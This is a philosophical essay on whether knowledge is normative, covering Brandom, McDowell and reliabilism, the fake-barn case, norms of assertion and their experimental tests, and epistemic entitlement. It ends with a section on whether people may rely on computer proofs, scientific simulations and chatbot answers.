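Infants are an awkward case for the distinction between knowledge* and knowledge. A one-year-old who watches her father hide a ball under a cup, and then lifts the cup, seems to know where the ball is. By seven she can give reasons. If Brandom is right, her knowledge* of where things are became knowledge at some point in between, although she may look for balls in much the same way as before. He can say that the change is gradual, since he requires only a rough grasp of how claims bear on one another. But then, for several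 years, there may be no definite answer to whether she knows where her toys are, while a reliabilist can say that she knew all along.

McDowell agrees with Sellars that only speakers occupy the space of reasons in the strict sense, but he doesn't think it is a mere courtesy to say that animals know things. An animal that runs from a predator is responding to something that is in fact a reason to run. It can't step back and ask whether this is a good reason, which McDowell thinks takes language. He treats whether animals have concepts as a choice about how to use a technical term. McDowell's view is easier to believe than Brandom's, but it leaves room for a reliabilist objection. If there is a genuine kind of knowledge that requires no grasp of reasons as reasons, reliabilists can ask why the pottery expert's colleagues don't mean that kind when they say that she knew.

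### Counting barns

Brandom thinks that reliabilists also misunderstand reliability itself. In his version of Goldman's fake-barn example, a driver is looking at the only real barn in a county with 999 facades. The other 99 counties in the state have only real barns, but in the rest of the country most apparent barns are facades. The driver can't tell the two apart and says "That's a barn" of every one he sees, so how often he is right depends on whether one counts across the county, the state or the country.

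The table uses some simplifying assumptions. Every county has 1,000 barn-like objects, every state has 100 counties, and the country has 50 states. In the other 49 states, each county has one real barn. The driver is equally likely to come across any object in the area.

| Area | Barn-like objects | Real barns | How often the driver is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| County | 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |
| State | 100,000 | 99,001 | 99% |
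| Country | 5,000,000 | 103,901 | 2% |

The equal sizes are an assumption. Brandom makes the other states larger, which would push the last figure even lower. He adds that real barns may outnumber facades in the world as a whole, which would make the driver reliable again.

The driver's eyesight and the barn in front of him are the same in every row. A success rate has to be measured over some set of cases, its reference class, and Brandom argues that nothing in nature makes the county, the state or the country the right one. A passenger who needs directions through the county has good reason to choose the driver's record there, but that choice comes from the passenger's interests. If knowing that this is a barn depends on being reliable about barns, natural facts alone don't settle whether the driver knows it is one.

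Choosing the smallest class does not help. If we count only the field in front of the driver, he is right every time, but so is anyone who makes a lucky guess.

A reliabilist can point out that each row of the table states a natural fact. "Reliable" might be like "nearby", which isn't normative even though it has to be completed by saying what something is near to. People's interests are natural facts too, so an anthropologist could find out which reference class someone has in mind. But that wouldn't show her who is right when one person thinks of the county and denies that the driver knows, while another thinks of the state and says he does. These two seem to disagree, though the reliabilist might say they don't really, any more than people in different cities disagree when they call different towns nearby. But most philosophers who discuss the case think the facades in the county count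 against the driver whatever the rest of the state is like, and a reliabilist who agrees with them has to explain why the county matters more.

### Reliability as an inference

According to Brandom, when we call someone reliable, we endorse an inference. Suppose Ben is sitting next to the driver and takes him to be reliable about barns. Brandom would say that Ben accepts the step from "The driver thinks there's a barn there" to "There's probably a barn there." The driver's belief thus gives Ben a reason for his own belief, even if the driver couldn't cite his own reliability. So reliability lies within the space of reasons, but the reason for trusting a belief can be held by someone other than the believer.

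This view explains the puzzling figures in the table. The inference is good if Ben knows only which state they are in, but not once he sees from the map that they have entered Barn Facade County. Čukljević (2021) explains in *McDowell and Brandom on Observational Knowledge* that these are different inferences because the second has an extra premise, so Ben can accept the first and reject the second without contradicting himself.

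But suppose Ben also knows that they have stopped in front of the county's one real barn. He can then safely conclude again that there is a barn there. Most people in Ben's place would still say that the driver was lucky and didn't know. To reach that verdict, Ben has to judge the driver's reliability by the facades and leave out what he knows about this barn. The account of reliability as an inference has no rule requiring this, so he has to choose which premises to include, much as the reliabilist had to choose which barns to count.

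Čukljević also asks whether somebody must actually make the inference. If so, a castaway alone on an island couldn't know by looking that there was a ship on the horizon. He thinks Brandom should require only that someone could credit her with this knowledge. This gives the right result for the castaway but doesn't help with the driver, since one possible judge would think of the county and another of the state.

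### Weighting the facades by distance

Zalabardo argues that a theory of knowledge based on objective probabilities doesn't have to choose an area. Instead of counting how often the driver is right about barn-like objects, he asks how likely the driver is to believe that there is a barn in front of him if there isn't one. The lower this probability, the more *sensitive* the belief is. If B stands for the driver's believing that he is facing a barn, the probability of B when there is no barn splits into two parts:

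P(B | no barn) = P(B | facade) × P(facade | no barn) + P(B | neither) × P(neither | no barn)

The driver almost always takes a facade for a barn and almost never takes an empty field for one, so P(B | facade) is close to 1 and P(B | neither) is close to 0. The sum is then roughly P(facade | no barn), the probability that he is facing a facade given that he isn't facing a barn.

Every facade in the universe contributes to this probability, in proportion to how likely the driver is to be in front of it. Zalabardo assumes for simplicity that this likelihood falls with distance, so facades down the road matter a good deal, those in other states matter a little, and those in another galaxy hardly matter. He expects the 999 facades in the county to make the belief too insensitive to be knowledge, regardless of what is outside the county.

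Suppose, to use invented numbers, that when the driver isn't facing a barn, there is an 80% chance that he is in Barn Facade County, a 15% chance that he is elsewhere in the state and a 5% chance that he is in another state. Suppose also that nine in ten of the barnless places he might look at in the county and in the other state have a facade, and that there are no facades elsewhere in his state. The probability that he is facing a facade is then 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.765. So when there is no barn in front of him, he believes about three times in four that there is one. This single figure covers the whole country and supports the usual verdict that he doesn't know.

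However, the result depends heavily on the figure of nine in ten, and even Barn Facade County presumably has far more empty fields than facades. If only one barnless place in a hundred has a facade, the same calculation gives 0.0085. The driver is then wrong less than 1% of the time, and his belief might count as knowledge under Zalabardo's test. One could raise the figure again by considering only the places where he sees something that looks like a barn, which seems reasonable but is another choice of reference class.

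The weights are also open to question. Sherrilyn Roush, whose theory Zalabardo adapts, pointed out that such probabilities depend on what one holds fixed. A palaeontologist may know that a certain dinosaur was a vegetarian, but she could have become a taxi driver and never formed an opinion about it. If one holds only the laws of nature fixed, the probability that she believes this, given that it is true, is tiny. Zalabardo replies that what matters is how many times more likely she is to believe it if it is true than if it is false. The possibility of driving a taxi lowers both probabilities in the same proportion. If it reduces them from 0.9 and 0.01 to 0.0009 and 0.00001, she is still 90 times more likely to believe it if it is true.

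This is a good answer about the palaeontologist, but it doesn't obviously carry over to the barns. Zalabardo wants to hold only the laws of nature fixed, and these don't determine where the driver is. Unless the driver's location is also fixed, no facade is closer to him than any other. If we fix his location, it is unclear why we shouldn't also fix his route, or the fact that he never leaves the county, each of which would change the weights. Zalabardo has a convincing reply to the idea that one must pick an area and ignore everything outside it, but he has not shown that nature alone settles how much each facade should count.

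### McDowell on seeing that something is so

McDowell thinks the trouble began with a mistake about justification. In *Knowledge and the Internal* (1995) he criticised the view that a person can secure justification by her own careful thinking, while truth is a further condition that the world may or may not satisfy. On this view two people could be equally well justified even if only one of them is right. She would then know, and the other would not, because of luck that has nothing to do with her reasons, and McDowell doesn't see how adding such luck could turn her belief into knowledge. He objects even more strongly to pure reliabilism. *McDowell and reason externalism* quotes his remark that, for reliabilists, only "superficial idiom" keeps people from attributing knowledge to thermometers that work properly.

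In McDowell's own view, the world can contribute to justification. When the witness at the bridge sees that the barrier is down, her reason for believing this is that she sees that it is down. Nobody can see that a barrier is down when it is up, so this reason rules out error. If she had hallucinated a barrier, she would not have had this reason, although it would have seemed to her that she did. McDowell's position is a form of disjunctivism. He holds that when something appears to a person to be so, she is aware of either a fact or a mere appearance, and that her justification differs in the two cases even if she can't tell which she is in.

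Brandom replied in 1995 that he agreed with everything McDowell had said and only wanted to add a social dimension. He imagines a woman in a dark room who seems to see a candle ten feet away. An onlooker knows there is a mirror five feet away and no candle behind it. The onlooker can regard her as entitled to her belief without sharing it. For Brandom, this explains how a person can be justified but wrong. It does not separate justification from truth altogether, because the onlooker judges both her entitlement and her claim.

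McDowell answered that Brandom had reversed his view, taking him to deny that any justification can exclude error when he had argued that seeing does. He can agree that the person in front of the mirror was not careless, but he would say that her justification is weaker than that of someone who sees a real candle.

If McDowell is right, philosophers can explain observational knowledge without allowing that people know things they can't vouch for. Brandom had rejected Sellars's recognition condition because he thought it would turn observation into inference, as if the witness noticed that she felt like saying "The barrier is down" and inferred from her reliability that it probably was. McDowell replies with Sellars's own point that one piece of knowledge can depend on another without being inferred from it. Someone who sees that a tie is green can defend her claim by saying "This is a good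 light for judging colours" or "I can tell a green thing when I see one," although she didn't infer the colour from either. McDowell thinks she doesn't even need a record of past successes to be confident that she can tell. That would spare him the regress Sellars had to answer, though it leaves open what gives her a right to her confidence.

Brandom and McDowell returned to the subject in 2010. As Čukljević reports the exchange, Brandom counts knowledge as inferential if the person reached it by reasoning, while McDowell counts it as inferential if justifying it requires appealing to an inference, however the person reached it. By McDowell's test, any knowledge the chicken-sexer has about the chicks is inferential, because her reliability is all that anyone can cite in favour of her belief. Brandom answered that the difference was mainly verbal. Čukljević finds this too conciliatory, since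 it seems to grant McDowell's complaint that Brandom's observational knowledge rests on an inference after all.

McDowell also doubts that the chicken-sexer has a belief about the chick in front of her. Nothing in her experience presents it as male, so he regards her verdict as a blind reaction. This is surprising, because she knows what "male" means and can draw the usual conclusions from it. It would be more plausible that she believes the chick is male but hasn't observed that it is. Čukljević imagines an advanced AI that responds reliably to its surroundings and can give and ask for reasons. It would satisfy Brandom's conditions for observational knowledge, but he expects McDowell to object that it lacks the sensory experience people have.

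Čukljević thinks the barn facades are a serious problem for McDowell. The driver is looking at a real barn in good light, and his eyes are fine. If he sees that it is a barn, he has a reason that excludes error, and McDowell must say that he knows. Some philosophers are willing to accept this. McDowell could say instead that the driver sees a barn but does not see *that* it is a barn, because facades surround him. But then whether he sees that it is a barn depends partly on the mistakes he would have made at other farms, and McDowell would have to say how far away those farms can be.

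## What permits an assertion, and whether epistemic norms bind, from 1993

Most philosophers deny that the driver in Barn Facade County knows he is looking at a barn. But if he points it out to his son and says "That's a barn," it would be harsh to tell him he should have kept quiet. Whether he did anything wrong depends on what a speaker needs to assert something properly. Philosophers' answers range from knowledge down to a best guess. If the answer is knowledge, then to call someone a knower is to say what she may tell other people, which would be one way for knowledge to be normative.

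### The knowledge rule

Timothy Williamson's *Knowing and asserting* (1996) starts from the hypothesis that assertion has rules, as a game does, and proposes a single one: assert something only if you know it. Such a rule is constitutive, meaning that it helps make assertion the practice it is, as the rules of chess do for chess. It is separate from prudence and morality. Turri points out in *The test of truth* (2013) that it may be unwise to checkmate a short-tempered mobster, but the rules of chess still allow it.

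Defenders of the rule rely on three kinds of evidence, the first of which comes from lotteries. Hinchman (2013), in *Assertion, Sincerity, and Knowledge*, describes Susan, who tells Andrew that his ticket has lost when she is relying only on the odds. She is almost certainly right, but something seems wrong with her remark, and defenders say the problem is that she doesn't know the ticket has lost.

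The second comes from how people ask for assertions and challenge them. "Do you know what time it is?" works as well as "What time is it?", and "Sorry, I don't know" is a good answer to either. "How do you know?" is a natural reply to most claims, including claims that aren't about the speaker. "You don't know that!" is more aggressive because, according to Turri, it rejects the speaker's authority outright, while "How do you know?" only asks her to show that she has it.

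The third is a puzzle about sentences such as "It is raining but I don't know it." This could easily be true, yet it sounds absurd. If a speaker may assert only what she knows, she must know both halves to assert the sentence, but knowing that it is raining would make the second half false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* quotes a similar explanation from G. E. Moore, who discovered the puzzle. He thought that someone who asserts something implies that she knows it.

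The lottery evidence is the weakest of the three. Turri leaves it out of his earlier defence, *The Express Knowledge Account* (2011), because he sees nothing wrong with asserting that someone will lose. The other two suggest that speakers present themselves as knowing what they assert, which is not quite the same as a rule against asserting something without knowing it. According to *Assertion and Its Many Norms* (2017), Williamson connects the rule to this self-presentation by arguing that anyone who does something that requires authority represents herself as having it. If the rule exists, that would explain why speakers present themselves as knowing, but they could do so for another reason.

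The rule is also strict. The witness who sees a barrier and says that the bridge is closed breaks the rule, although she is right and could not have discovered that the barrier belonged to a film crew. Williamson accepts that a person can have excellent evidence for an assertion she isn't warranted in making.

Even if Williamson is right, his rule doesn't settle what knowledge is. A speed limit makes it illegal to drive at sixty miles an hour, but speed is still a physical quantity. Similarly, a reliabilist could accept the rule and say that people may assert only true beliefs produced by reliable processes. So the rule makes knowledge matter to what people may say, but it doesn't support claim (b), that knowing requires an entitlement no description of causes captures.

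### Assertion as commitment

Williamson's rule concerns what a speaker needs before she speaks, while a rival view defines assertion by the responsibility she takes on when she speaks. In Brandom's scorekeeping model, she becomes answerable for her claim and lets others use it. On this view, a liar and a lucky guesser make assertions as fully as a careful witness does, because others can hold them to what they said.

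The view explains most of the same evidence. Someone who asks "How do you know?" is asking the speaker to meet the responsibility she has taken on. Someone who says "It is raining but I don't know it" accepts that responsibility while admitting that she can't meet it. Susan's case is harder to explain, because she can defend her claim by citing excellent odds. But her assertion would also permit Andrew to reason from it, and he would be foolish to tear up his ticket on her word.

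John MacFarlane's version stresses that a speaker must take back an earlier assertion if it is not true as judged from her present situation. He once told his mother that fish sticks were tasty, but his tastes have changed, and he says he would now retract the claim. Kneer and Marsili review the experiments in *The truth about assertion and retraction* and conclude that ordinary speakers recognise no such requirement. This is a problem for MacFarlane's rule, but less of one for Brandom, whose model only needs a speaker to lose her entitlement when she can't answer a good challenge, whether or not she formally takes anything back.

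If assertion is commitment, then making a claim gives a speaker a normative standing even when she knows nothing about the subject. Brandom still needs entitlement, which someone who is merely guessing lacks, to conclude that *knowing* is normative.

### Assertion on weak evidence

In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue that people may assert things they don't know, aren't sure of, and even think less likely than not. Miriam has one of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery and has entered it instead of saving for retirement. Lucy tells her, "You're not going to win the lottery!" This is sensible to say, although on the usual view Lucy can't know it. Liam thinks there is a 55% chance that John will bring Indian food to dinner. When asked what John will bring, Liam says, "He'll bring Indian." And if Claire has 500 of the lottery tickets while 1,500 colleagues have one each,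 it seems fine to predict "It'll be Claire," though her chance is only one in four.

Mandelkern and Dorst also describe a case that a lower standard for predictions would not explain. A quiz contestant has to say when the Seven Years' War started, and she says she knows only that it was in the 1700s. The host tells her to guess, and she says, "The war started in 1760." Nobody would object, although she has just said that she doesn't know. If this is a guess and not an assertion, Mandelkern and Dorst want a way of telling the two apart that doesn't build the stricter norm into the definition of "assertion".

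They find further evidence in ordinary conversation. People often invite assertions by asking "What do you think will happen?" and rarely by asking "What are you certain of?" Someone who hears Liam's answer can report that he thinks John will bring Indian food, but not that he is sure of it. "Are you sure?" is a normal reply to Liam, while "Do you think that?" is odd, presumably because his answer already showed that he does.

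Mandelkern and Dorst also use Moore's puzzle to argue against the knowledge rule. The contestant can say that she doesn't know when the war started and then say that it started in 1760, but she can't say "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did." If that sentence sounded bad because she lacks knowledge, the guess should sound just as bad by itself. "Miriam lost, but I wouldn't bet my life that she lost" is odd too, and nobody thinks that speakers must be willing to bet their lives on what they say. Mandelkern and Dorst suggest that speakers have to act as if they were certain while making an assertion, but they admit that they don't know why such a norm would exist.

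On their own view, people should say what they believe, and both belief and assertion trade accuracy against informativeness. For example, "John will bring something" is safe but useless. The acceptable risk of being wrong varies with the occasion. A grocery clerk saying where the squash is can take more risk than a witness under oath, who must be careful about everything.

A commitment theorist can accept these examples and still find a difference between the contestant and Ana, who told Ben that the bridge was closed. If a viewer repeats the date and turns out to be wrong, the contestant can excuse herself by saying that she was only guessing. Ana couldn't excuse herself that way if the bridge turned out to be open. Mandelkern and Dorst would object that this distinguishes the two by a norm, but anyone can observe whether listeners accept such an excuse. If Mandelkern and Dorst are right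 about the contestant, though, people don't need knowledge to assert something. Calling Ana a knower would then be a way of telling Ben how far he can rely on her, and would have little to do with whether she was allowed to tell him that the bridge was closed.

### What the experiments found

Turri tested how American adults judge assertions. In the first of his six experiments, 66 people read about Maria, a watch collector who keeps an inventory that she knows is extremely accurate but not perfect. A dinner guest asks whether she has a certain Rolex, and the inventory lists it. When the inventory was right, only 3% of readers said that Maria should not tell her guest that she has the watch. When it was wrong, about 80% did, although her evidence was the same. In a later experiment with 105 people, it made no significant difference whether the question came from a curious neighbour, an insurance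 appraiser or a federal prosecutor. When 116 people could choose among seven answers, the most common choice when the inventory was wrong was that Maria should say it was "probably" right. Turri concluded that assertion requires truth, as it must if it requires knowledge.

Kneer, in *The norm of assertion* (2018), found nearly the opposite. In his first experiment, 337 people read about June, who tells a friend the time by a station clot that, unknown to her, has stopped. In the second, 350 people read that Jill had a Buick for years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. The table shows how many readers accepted an assertion that was well supported but false.

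| Experiment | Question | Readers who accepted the false assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Turri, inventory | Should she tell her guest? | About 20% |
| Turri, inventory, three questioners | Should she say it? | 30% |
| Kneer, stopped clock | Should she say it? | 65% |
| Kneer, stopped clock | Is it appropriate or permitted? | 85% |
| Kneer, Jill's car | Should he assert it? | 65% |
| Kneer, Jill's car | Is it appropriate? | 90% |

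Kneer also tested a version in which the stopped clock happened to show the right time. Of the participants asked what June should say, 38% thought she knew the time, but 95% thought she should say it. This counts against the knowledge rule in particular, because her statement was true.

In his fourth experiment, 149 people judged a case in which Carlos tells a stranger at an airport that the flight to Paris leaves from gate 24. When Carlos had read this on the departures monitor, 93% found his statement acceptable. When he only had a hunch, 16% did, although 85% agreed that he believed it. Belief alone therefore seems not to be enough to make an assertion acceptable, at least when the listener has a flight to catch. Mandelkern and Dorst could reply that the standard for assertion is high in this situation.

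Marsili and Wiegmann (2021), in *Should I say that?*, attribute much of the conflict to an ambiguity in "should". The word can refer to what would serve a person's purpose or to what a rule requires of her. In the first sense, a lost driver looking for the hospital should turn left if it is on the left, even if all the signs point right. When Marsili and Wiegmann repeated Turri's first experiment and asked people which sense they had meant, most had meant the first. The researchers then changed the story, including its tenses, so that most readers took the question to be about a rule. Those readers overwhelmingly accepted assertions that were justified but false.

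This can't be the whole explanation, because Kneer also asked what June "should" say, and 65% still accepted her false statement. According to Kneer and Marsili, Reuter and Brössel (2018) suggested another cause in *No Knowledge Required*. Maria has a reason to hedge because she knows that her inventory contains mistakes, while June has no reason to distrust the clock. In his reply, *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification*, Turri reports a failed attempt to replicate their result and argues that people's standard of justification for assertions itself depends on truth. In two other experiments, in *The distinctive "should" of assertability* (2017), truth was a better predictor of what people thought a speaker should say than morality, etiquette or folly. But Marsili and Wiegmann would expect that too, since a speaker who wants to answer a question correctly needs a true answer.

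Defenders of the knowledge rule can also say that people confuse what is permitted with what is excusable. Turri's last experiment gives them some support. Doreen drives at 60 miles an hour in a 55 zone because a mechanic has made her speedometer inaccurate. Only 49% of readers said that her speed was in any sense incorrect, although all of them had just agreed that it was over the limit. Similarly, 46% said that Robert's statement was incorrect when he told his guests about a coin in his library that a thief had just stolen. So about half of the readers denied that a blameless person had done anything incorrect, but Kneer's figures for appropriateness are much higher than that. Marsili and Wiegmann also let people answer that the speaker had broken the norm inadvertently, and almost nobody chose that answer.

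Kneer and Marsili conclude that an assertion must be true to succeed but not to be permissible. Both have taken part in the dispute, but the excuse theory has no good explanation for the last two results. If Kneer and Marsili are right, the driver and the witness at the film crew's barrier both spoke properly, and the standing a speaker needs is a right to the claim, not knowledge. But the experiments don't show what gives a speaker that right. Carlos's monitor is both a reason he can cite and a reliable source, so the result fits both Sellars's view and Goldman's.

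### Entitlement without reasons

Tyler Burge argued in *Content Preservation* (1993) that a person can have a right to a belief without being able to give any reason for it. He uses "warrant" for whatever gives someone an epistemic right to a belief, and distinguishes two kinds. A justification consists of reasons that the believer can access. An entitlement is a warrant that the believer need not understand or have access to. A four-year-old who sees that the traffic light is green is entitled to her belief, even though she can't explain why people may trust their eyes.

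In *Perceptual Entitlement* (2003), Burge argued that this right requires perception to be reliable in the normal environment, the one in which perceptual states came to represent what they do. If scientists secretly began feeding a woman false experiences this morning, she is still entitled to her beliefs, although the process behind them now produces mostly falsehoods. Goldman's 1979 theory, at least in its simplest form, implies that she is not justified.

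Brandom's entitlement can also come without reasons, but it is a standing that speakers grant one another. Suppose a girl's neighbours wrongly think she is colour-blind but have never told her. On Brandom's model, every one of them denies that she is entitled to say that the light is green, and a scorekeeper who knows better can only say that they are mistaken. For Burge, their opinion of her makes no difference. She would need to reconsider only if she acquired a reason of her own for doubt. His entitlement is therefore normative without being social, and infants and animals can have it. (Burge later asked whether people are entitled to rely on computers.)

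Crispin Wright used "entitlement" differently in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004). The witness can learn from looking at the barrier only if her eyes are working. She could have them tested, but she would then have to trust the optician's equipment and her own hearing. Wright holds that she is entitled to take such a presupposition for granted if she has no sufficient reason to doubt it, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure. For Wright, this right to trust her eyes is different from having evidence that they work. Unlike Burge's entitlement, which supports ordinary beliefs about traffic lights, Wright's supports what people have to assume before they can gather evidence at all.

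Carrie Jenkins objected in *Entitlement and Rationality* (2007) that Wright hadn't shown such trust to be rational in the epistemic sense. Someone who refused to trust her eyes would never find out anything, so she has a good reason to trust them if she wants to find things out. But that doesn't make her eyes any more likely to work. Wright can reply that every inquirer has to trust something. This seems true, but it suggests that the right to trust comes from what inquirers want to do.

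### Can a norm of belief guide a believer?

Even if people agreed on the norms, someone might ask why she should care about them. The rules of chess give a person a reason to move her rook in straight lines only if she has a reason to play chess. If the norms of assertion and belief are similar, they may be definite but have no authority of their own.

In *Against Content Normativity* (2009), Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss argue against the idea that norms are essential to belief. Their first point is that calling a true belief "correct" may just be another way of saying that it is true, which implies nothing about what anyone ought to do.

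Glüer and Wikforss then argue that a norm of truth couldn't guide anyone. Suppose the norm is to believe that the bridge is closed only if it is closed. To follow it, Ben has to decide whether the bridge is closed, and once he has decided, he already has the belief he wanted guidance about. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen replied in 2010 that this confuses the norm's condition, which is that the bridge is closed, with Ben's opinion about whether it is. Glüer and Wikforss answered that Ben can act on the norm only through his opinion. They seem right, but a better reply to them is that the norm of truth explains why Ben should follow other norms that can guide him, such as the norm of checking the evidence.

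Another way out is to appeal to Sellars's standards for how things ought to be. Ben's beliefs might be subject to such a standard without his following it, just as the clock ought to strike on the hour. But the clock's owner has to be able to follow a rule, and she uses beliefs to do so. Glüer and Wikforss make this point against anyone who uses rules to explain what it is to believe something. Either following the rule requires further beliefs, which starts a regress, or the rule doesn't help explain belief.

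Brandom avoids the regress because his norms are implicit in practice, but he has to show that they explain something that training and habit don't. This challenge threatens claim (c), that only reasoners have beliefs, insofar as Brandom supports it with a normative theory of belief. It threatens claim (b) less, because a person could have beliefs for purely psychological reasons and still need an entitlement to know.

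### Norms that serve goals

David Papineau's *There Are No Norms of Belief* (2013) threatens (b) more directly. He denies that beliefs are subject to any special kind of norm. On his view, people usually have good practical or moral reasons to want true beliefs, but no further norm governs what they ought to believe. Others, such as Kornblith, keep epistemic norms but explain them in terms of people's goals.

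Thomas Kelly objected to this approach in *Epistemic Rationality as Instrumental Rationality* (2003). A person may not care whether Bertrand Russell was left-handed, but if he comes across strong evidence that Russell was, he has a strong reason to believe it. A filmgoer who hopes not to learn the ending still has good reason to believe a friend who blurts it out. If reasons for belief came from goals, it seems that neither person would have a reason to believe what he learned.

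Adam Leite replied in 2007 that Kelly had conflated what the evidence supports with what a person ought to believe. The friend's remark supports a belief about the ending whatever the filmgoer wants, but whether she ought to have that belief may still depend on her goals.

This works well for someone who never forms an opinion about Russell, but less well for someone who is convinced by the evidence that he was left-handed and concludes that he was right-handed. She seems to be making a mistake, even if she will never have any use for the answer. A defender of the goal-based view can reply that she is indulging a bad habit, and that people who reason this way will sooner or later get something important wrong. But Kelly can suppose that she does it only once, on a subject that will never matter. If she is still making a mistake, evidence has some authority that her goals don't explain. If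 we can say only that her belief doesn't fit the evidence, Papineau can agree and still deny that she has broken any norm.

Claim (a), that "knows" is a term of appraisal, holds either way. People call a knife sharp to praise it, and sharpness matters because of what they want to cut. "Knower" could be praise of the same kind. The stronger reading of (b), that causal facts don't settle who is entitled to what, needs more support than this, and the case of Russell's left hand is some of the best evidence for it. The case is evidence that reasons have authority, but it doesn't show that this authority depends on a community or on anyone's keeping score.

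Assertion gives people a further reason to care about these norms, because hearers rely on what speakers tell them. Suppose Ana has no interest in whether the bridge is closed, but she makes up a closure and tells Ben, who drives ten miles out of his way. Ben has a complaint against her that doesn't depend on her goals. Papineau can allow this, because he accepts moral reasons. So even someone who rejects every norm of belief can hold Ana responsible for what she told Ben.

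## Reliability as a ground for believing machines, from 1998

Ben took Ana's word that the bridge was closed. A driver who reads "The bridge is closed" on a chatbot's screen can decide whether to believe it without first settling whether the chatbot knows or claims anything. People believe thermometers and shop tills without thinking that these devices know anything. Grindrod's *Computational Beliefs* uses its title phrase for beliefs that people form from the output of a machine-learning algorithm. The driver may be entitled to such a belief until she has a reason to doubt it, or she may first need evidence that the system is usually right.

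### Burge on computer proof

In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring regions match. They had reduced the problem to 1,834 cases, and checking these took more steps than any person could follow. Thomas Tymoczko concluded in 1979 that mathematics had become partly experimental. He thought that anyone who accepts the theorem assumes that carefully written programs reliably output truths, and that people can learn only from experience that they do.

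Burge disagreed in *Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds* (1998). Duede and Davey explain his view in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, starting with memory. Halfway through a long proof, a mathematician remembers that she has already proved a lemma, and continues. She hasn't tested her memory, and "My memory is reliable" isn't one of her premises. Her conclusion rests on the reasoning she remembers. For Burge, Appel and Haken's program was another resource for their reasoning, and such resources "are, other things equal, to be believed." News of a hardware fault would remove this entitlement, but nobody has to prove in advance that the hardware works. Kai-Yee Wong, who draws on Burge, calls the role of experience in such cases "enabling". A mathematician needs her eyes to read a printout, but what she sees is not her ground for believing the theorem.

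Burge had already defended a similar view of testimony. Begby, in a review of Burge's *Cognition through Understanding*, quotes the view's central principle, which is roughly that a person is entitled to accept what someone presents to her as true if she understands it and has no stronger reasons against it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* gives the argument in three steps: speech and writing indicate thought, thought indicates a rational source, and rational sources can be relied on to present the truth. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (2013) finds two default entitlements in this account, to rely on one's own understanding of the words and to rely on the rationality of their source.

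Appel and Haken's printout has an obvious rational source, since mathematicians wrote the program. The chatbot's sentences are as easy to understand as Ana's, but intelligible sentences were good evidence of a rational source only while few other things produced them. A driver who has heard that chatbots print fluent falsehoods has a reason for doubt, so Burge's principle may no longer entitle her to believe the reply. It may still entitle her neighbour, who reads the same reply without having heard this. Burge could accept this difference, because entitlement always depends on what reasons for doubt a person has, but it makes his principle least useful to the people who know most about the machine.

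Burge later withdrew his 1993 claim that someone could learn a theorem from another person's word without any empirical support. By 2013 he thought that the hearer's warrant rests partly on perceiving that somebody said something. The same presumably applies to reading a printout. This change matters more to philosophers of mathematics than to the driver, who wants to know whether she needs evidence that the machine is reliable. Burge's view on that question hardly changed. He still held that a hearer doesn't have to infer the truth of what she hears from the speaker's reliability. He isn't a reliabilist, however. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks every entitlement requires a reliable competence but none consists in reliability alone.

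Duede and Davey agree with Burge about the four-colour theorem but deny that his argument covers language models. Appel and Haken understood their program, and could in principle have said at any moment which case it was checking and how. It carried out their reasoning, only faster. Nobody can give such an account of a trained neural network, even though engineers understand the training procedure and can look up every weight. If a network had learned to recognise maps that can be coloured with four colours, made no mistakes in testing, and then passed all 1,834 cases, mathematicians would have strong inductive evidence for the theorem, but no proof. They could get a proof if a model wrote one out in a formal language and a program they understood checked each step, even if nobody understood the model or could read the whole proof.

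Under this arrangement, mathematicians trust the checker instead of the model. The driver has no such checker for bridges, only a link to the county's traffic page, and if she reads it, she believes the county rather than the chatbot. For anything she can't check, she needs inductive evidence of how often the system is right. Even Appel and Haken had to test their program before they relied on it. Duede and Davey reply that the tests only showed that the computer was doing the mathematicians' reasoning for them. A reliabilist can answer that believing the printout without the tests would have been rash.

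### Informants and indicators

In *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), Edward Craig asked what people need a concept of knowledge for. He answered that they need to pick out good informants, people who will tell them the truth about the question at hand. He distinguished informants from things that merely carry information, which can be called indicators. A wet coat indicates rain, but an indicator is useful only to someone who knows what it indicates. The coat's owner can tell someone that it is raining. An informant can also understand why the other person is asking. If Ben asks Ana whether the bridge is open, she may add that the road beyond it is flooded.

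So a person can use an indicator without believing what it displays. Suppose an electrician has wired a road sign backwards, so that it reads "open" whenever the bridge is closed. A driver who knows this can rely on the sign by believing the opposite of what it reads. Ben could do the same with a habitual liar, but he would then be treating the liar as an indicator.

A chatbot resembles an informant because it answers the driver's own question and may add that there is a detour. The driver can leave open whether it can make a claim in the full sense and treat its reply as an indicator, but she then needs to know how well such replies match the facts. Craig also noted that a good informant is of little use unless people can recognise one by some feature that correlates with being right. Ana's muddy boots, for example, might show that she has just come from the bridge. A chatbot's true and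 false replies can look exactly alike, so the driver needs some other sign, such as the system's results in tests.

### Evidence about systems nobody can follow

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek addressed a similar problem in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) about scientific simulations, which can involve far more calculations than anyone could check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* adds that such programs often only approximate the solutions to a model's equations, to an acceptable degree. Durán and Formanek applied Goldman's theory to simulations and called their view computational reliabilism. They hold that a person is justified in believing a simulation's result if a reliable simulation produced it, even if she can't follow how.

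They named four sources of evidence for reliability. The first is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations closely enough and that its results match measurements. The second is robustness, which means that a simulation's results hold when its assumptions change. The third is the record of earlier successes and failures, and the fourth is the judgement of experts.

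Some of this carries over to chatbots. Testers can compare a chatbot's answers with known answers, which is a kind of validation, and can test robustness by rewording the same question. But verification has no clear counterpart, because a language model isn't supposed to solve a set of equations describing its subject. A chatbot's track record can also become outdated overnight, because the developer can replace the underlying model with one that may fail on questions the old one answered correctly.

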